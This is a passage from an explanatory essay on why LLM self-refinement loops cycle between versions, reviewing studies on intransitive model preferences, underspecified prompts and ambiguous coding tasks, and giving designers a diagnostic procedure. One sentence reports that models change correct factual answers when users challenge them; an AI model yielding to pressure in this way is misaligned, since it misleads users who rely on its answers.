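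Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model switches between several rankings, each internally consistent. Assuming several rankings often predicted choices better than assuming one. A single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices on the two factual tasks and the moral dilemmas, but its choices between jokes required about three. DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices required about three even for city populations. If a judge changed rankings between rounds, a loop could return to a version the judge had already rejected.

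The factual tasks count against the inference, because "Which city has the greater population?" specifies the objective almost completely. But a model can break the rule without producing a cycle. If A beat C only 75% of the time in the example, the model would still prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. JEV's probabilities had the right direction in 98.4% of triples but satisfied the stricter rule in only 80.2%. Errors that depend on the particular pair could also break the rule without a second ranking, for instance if two cities in the same state were easier for a model to compare.

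### What vague instructions do

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) call a prompt underspecified when it omits essential requirements, so that several valid but inconsistent behaviours remain possible. They collected 60 requirements for three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products) and wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for one task.

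In 41.1% of cases, models complied at least 98% of the time with a requirement that the prompt didn't state. But compliance with unstated requirements varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as compliance with stated ones, and was nearly twice as likely to fall by more than 20% when the model was updated.

Stating all the requirements at once caused a different problem because models then met them less reliably. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When prompts stated 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them on average and Llama 3.3 70B met 79.7%. Some requirements conflicted, but compliance also fell for others that had no obvious conflict. GPT-4o's compliance with an instruction to use analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

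These figures suggest that a longer specification could make a loop less stable. If GPT-4o met each of 19 requirements independently 85% of the time, it would meet all of them in only about 5% of attempts. A loop that rewrote the whole text to repair one failure would then usually break something else. When the researchers let an optimiser choose which requirements to state, average compliance rose by 3.8% and the prompts became more than 40% shorter.

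In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,304 short programming tasks so that each could mean more than one thing. One task called for strings containing a "pattern", which could be literal text or a formula that matches many strings. Models wrote five programs per task, and the researchers counted how many pairs of programs gave different test results.

On one set of tasks, the share of conflicting program pairs rose from 14.1% with clear requirements to 28.3% with ambiguous ones for GPT-4, and from 6.8% to 17.5% for DeepSeek-V3. So about half of GPT-4's disagreement would probably have occurred without the ambiguity. Ambiguity slightly reduced CodeLlama's conflict rate on the harder tasks, which it rarely solved.

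Neither study measured oscillation over rounds. The prompt study compared prompts and model versions, and the programming study compared separate samples. A loop that picks between two meanings at random returns to an earlier one only by chance. Sustained alternation requires something in the loop that favors switching away from the current choice, such as an instruction to change the text or a critic who reads the requirement the other way.

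### Clarifying the goal partway through

The most direct test would be to clarify the objective of a loop that is already cycling and measure whether the cycling stops. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment.

The closest study on this question is *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including essays, legal questions and mathematics. Each problem had a hidden checklist of about ten items. Over five turns, models either revised without guidance or were told which items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose by only 1.8 points without guidance, while Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points with guidance, reaching 98.4%.

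The checklist was the same in both conditions, so the gain came from telling the models about it. But a list of failed items both clarifies the standard and locates the errors, and the study doesn't separate these effects. The study also wasn't designed to measure cycling, but with a score of 98.4%, few answers could have been fixing one item by breaking another in every round, so guidance didn't cause widespread cycling in the strongest models.

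In the 12-turn study by Javaji and colleagues, each instruction stayed fixed. For research ideas, the meaning changed most in the first few turns, and by turn 5 all the models were making only small changes. The vague request to "refine" an idea kept it closest to its starting point.

### Testing the claim in both directions

How clearly a loop's objective is specified does not reliably predict how often it oscillates, which suggests that underspecification is not the main cause. For example, models change their answers to factual questions when users challenge them, even though the right answer is by definition the best one.

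Models often settle quickly when their goals are vague. When models revised their own system prompts, they stopped most often when they had no goal. A model with no standard to meet can decide that it has nothing to change, while an instruction to "improve" can make almost any version look unfinished. Settling therefore shows only that the model has a strong default, and the objective may still be incomplete.

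A vague objective can still contribute to oscillation. It may have contributed to Gemini 3 Pro's returning personas and GPT-5.1's constant renaming, since neither model's instructions defined success.

How strongly oscillation suggests an underspecified objective depends on how often loops oscillate when their objectives are underspecified and how often they do when their objectives are complete. Nobody has measured either rate. If the rates were 30% and 20%, seeing oscillation would multiply the odds of underspecification by 1.5. A designer who had thought underspecification 50% likely should then think it 60% likely, which is a reason to investigate but not to rewrite the instructions straight away.

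### Finding the cause of a particular cycle

A designer can narrow down the cause by saving the states a loop alternates between and changing one thing at a time. The first step is to resample by running the next call many times from each saved state, including the transcript up to that point if the loop keeps one. If version A leads to B in 11 of 20 calls and B leads to A in 9 of 20, the next version hardly depends on the current one, and the returns to earlier versions are probably chance. If the counts are 18 and 17, the loop really does reverse itself.

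The next step is to hold the critic's standard constant. The designer writes down one set of criteria and weights, has the critic score each version separately against them, and stores the scores. Reusing an old critique wouldn't work, because comments on version A may not apply to version B. If the cycle stops, probably either the critic's demands were shifting or its pairwise comparisons were circular. To tell which, the designer can repeat the pairwise comparisons with the same fixed criteria. If the cycle persists over many repetitions, that suggests the cause is how the critic combines the criteria.

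To test for underspecification, the designer adds a sentence that settles the choice between the recurring versions, such as "Prefer completeness to brevity", and changes nothing else. Any extra text can change a model's behaviour, so the designer should compare the result with that of adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Asking the model whether its instructions are ambiguous is a poor substitute, because in the programming study only about half of the requirements that models flagged as ambiguous were ambiguous, and Claude 3.5 flagged nearly everything.

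If clarifying the requirements doesn't stop the oscillation, they may conflict. Finding one output that satisfies all of them rules this out, and the designer can then restart the loop from that output. If the loop stays there, it had been unable to find that output, perhaps for lack of information, but if it moves away, it isn't following its objective. Failing to find such an output doesn't prove that the requirements conflict, but removing them one at a time can show which ones keep the loop moving.

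When several agents are involved, the last change is to have them update in turn, which is worth trying even if clarifying the objective has already stopped the cycle. In the headline example, telling both agents to prefer a formal tone would end the alternation at once, although the score already ranked every page. The instruction would help the agents coordinate without filling any gap in the objective, so a designer who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the objective was underspecified.

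Each comparison needs enough runs to distinguish a real difference from chance. If a loop cycles in 60% of runs and a change lowers this to 30%, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 40 runs with the change and 40 without it.
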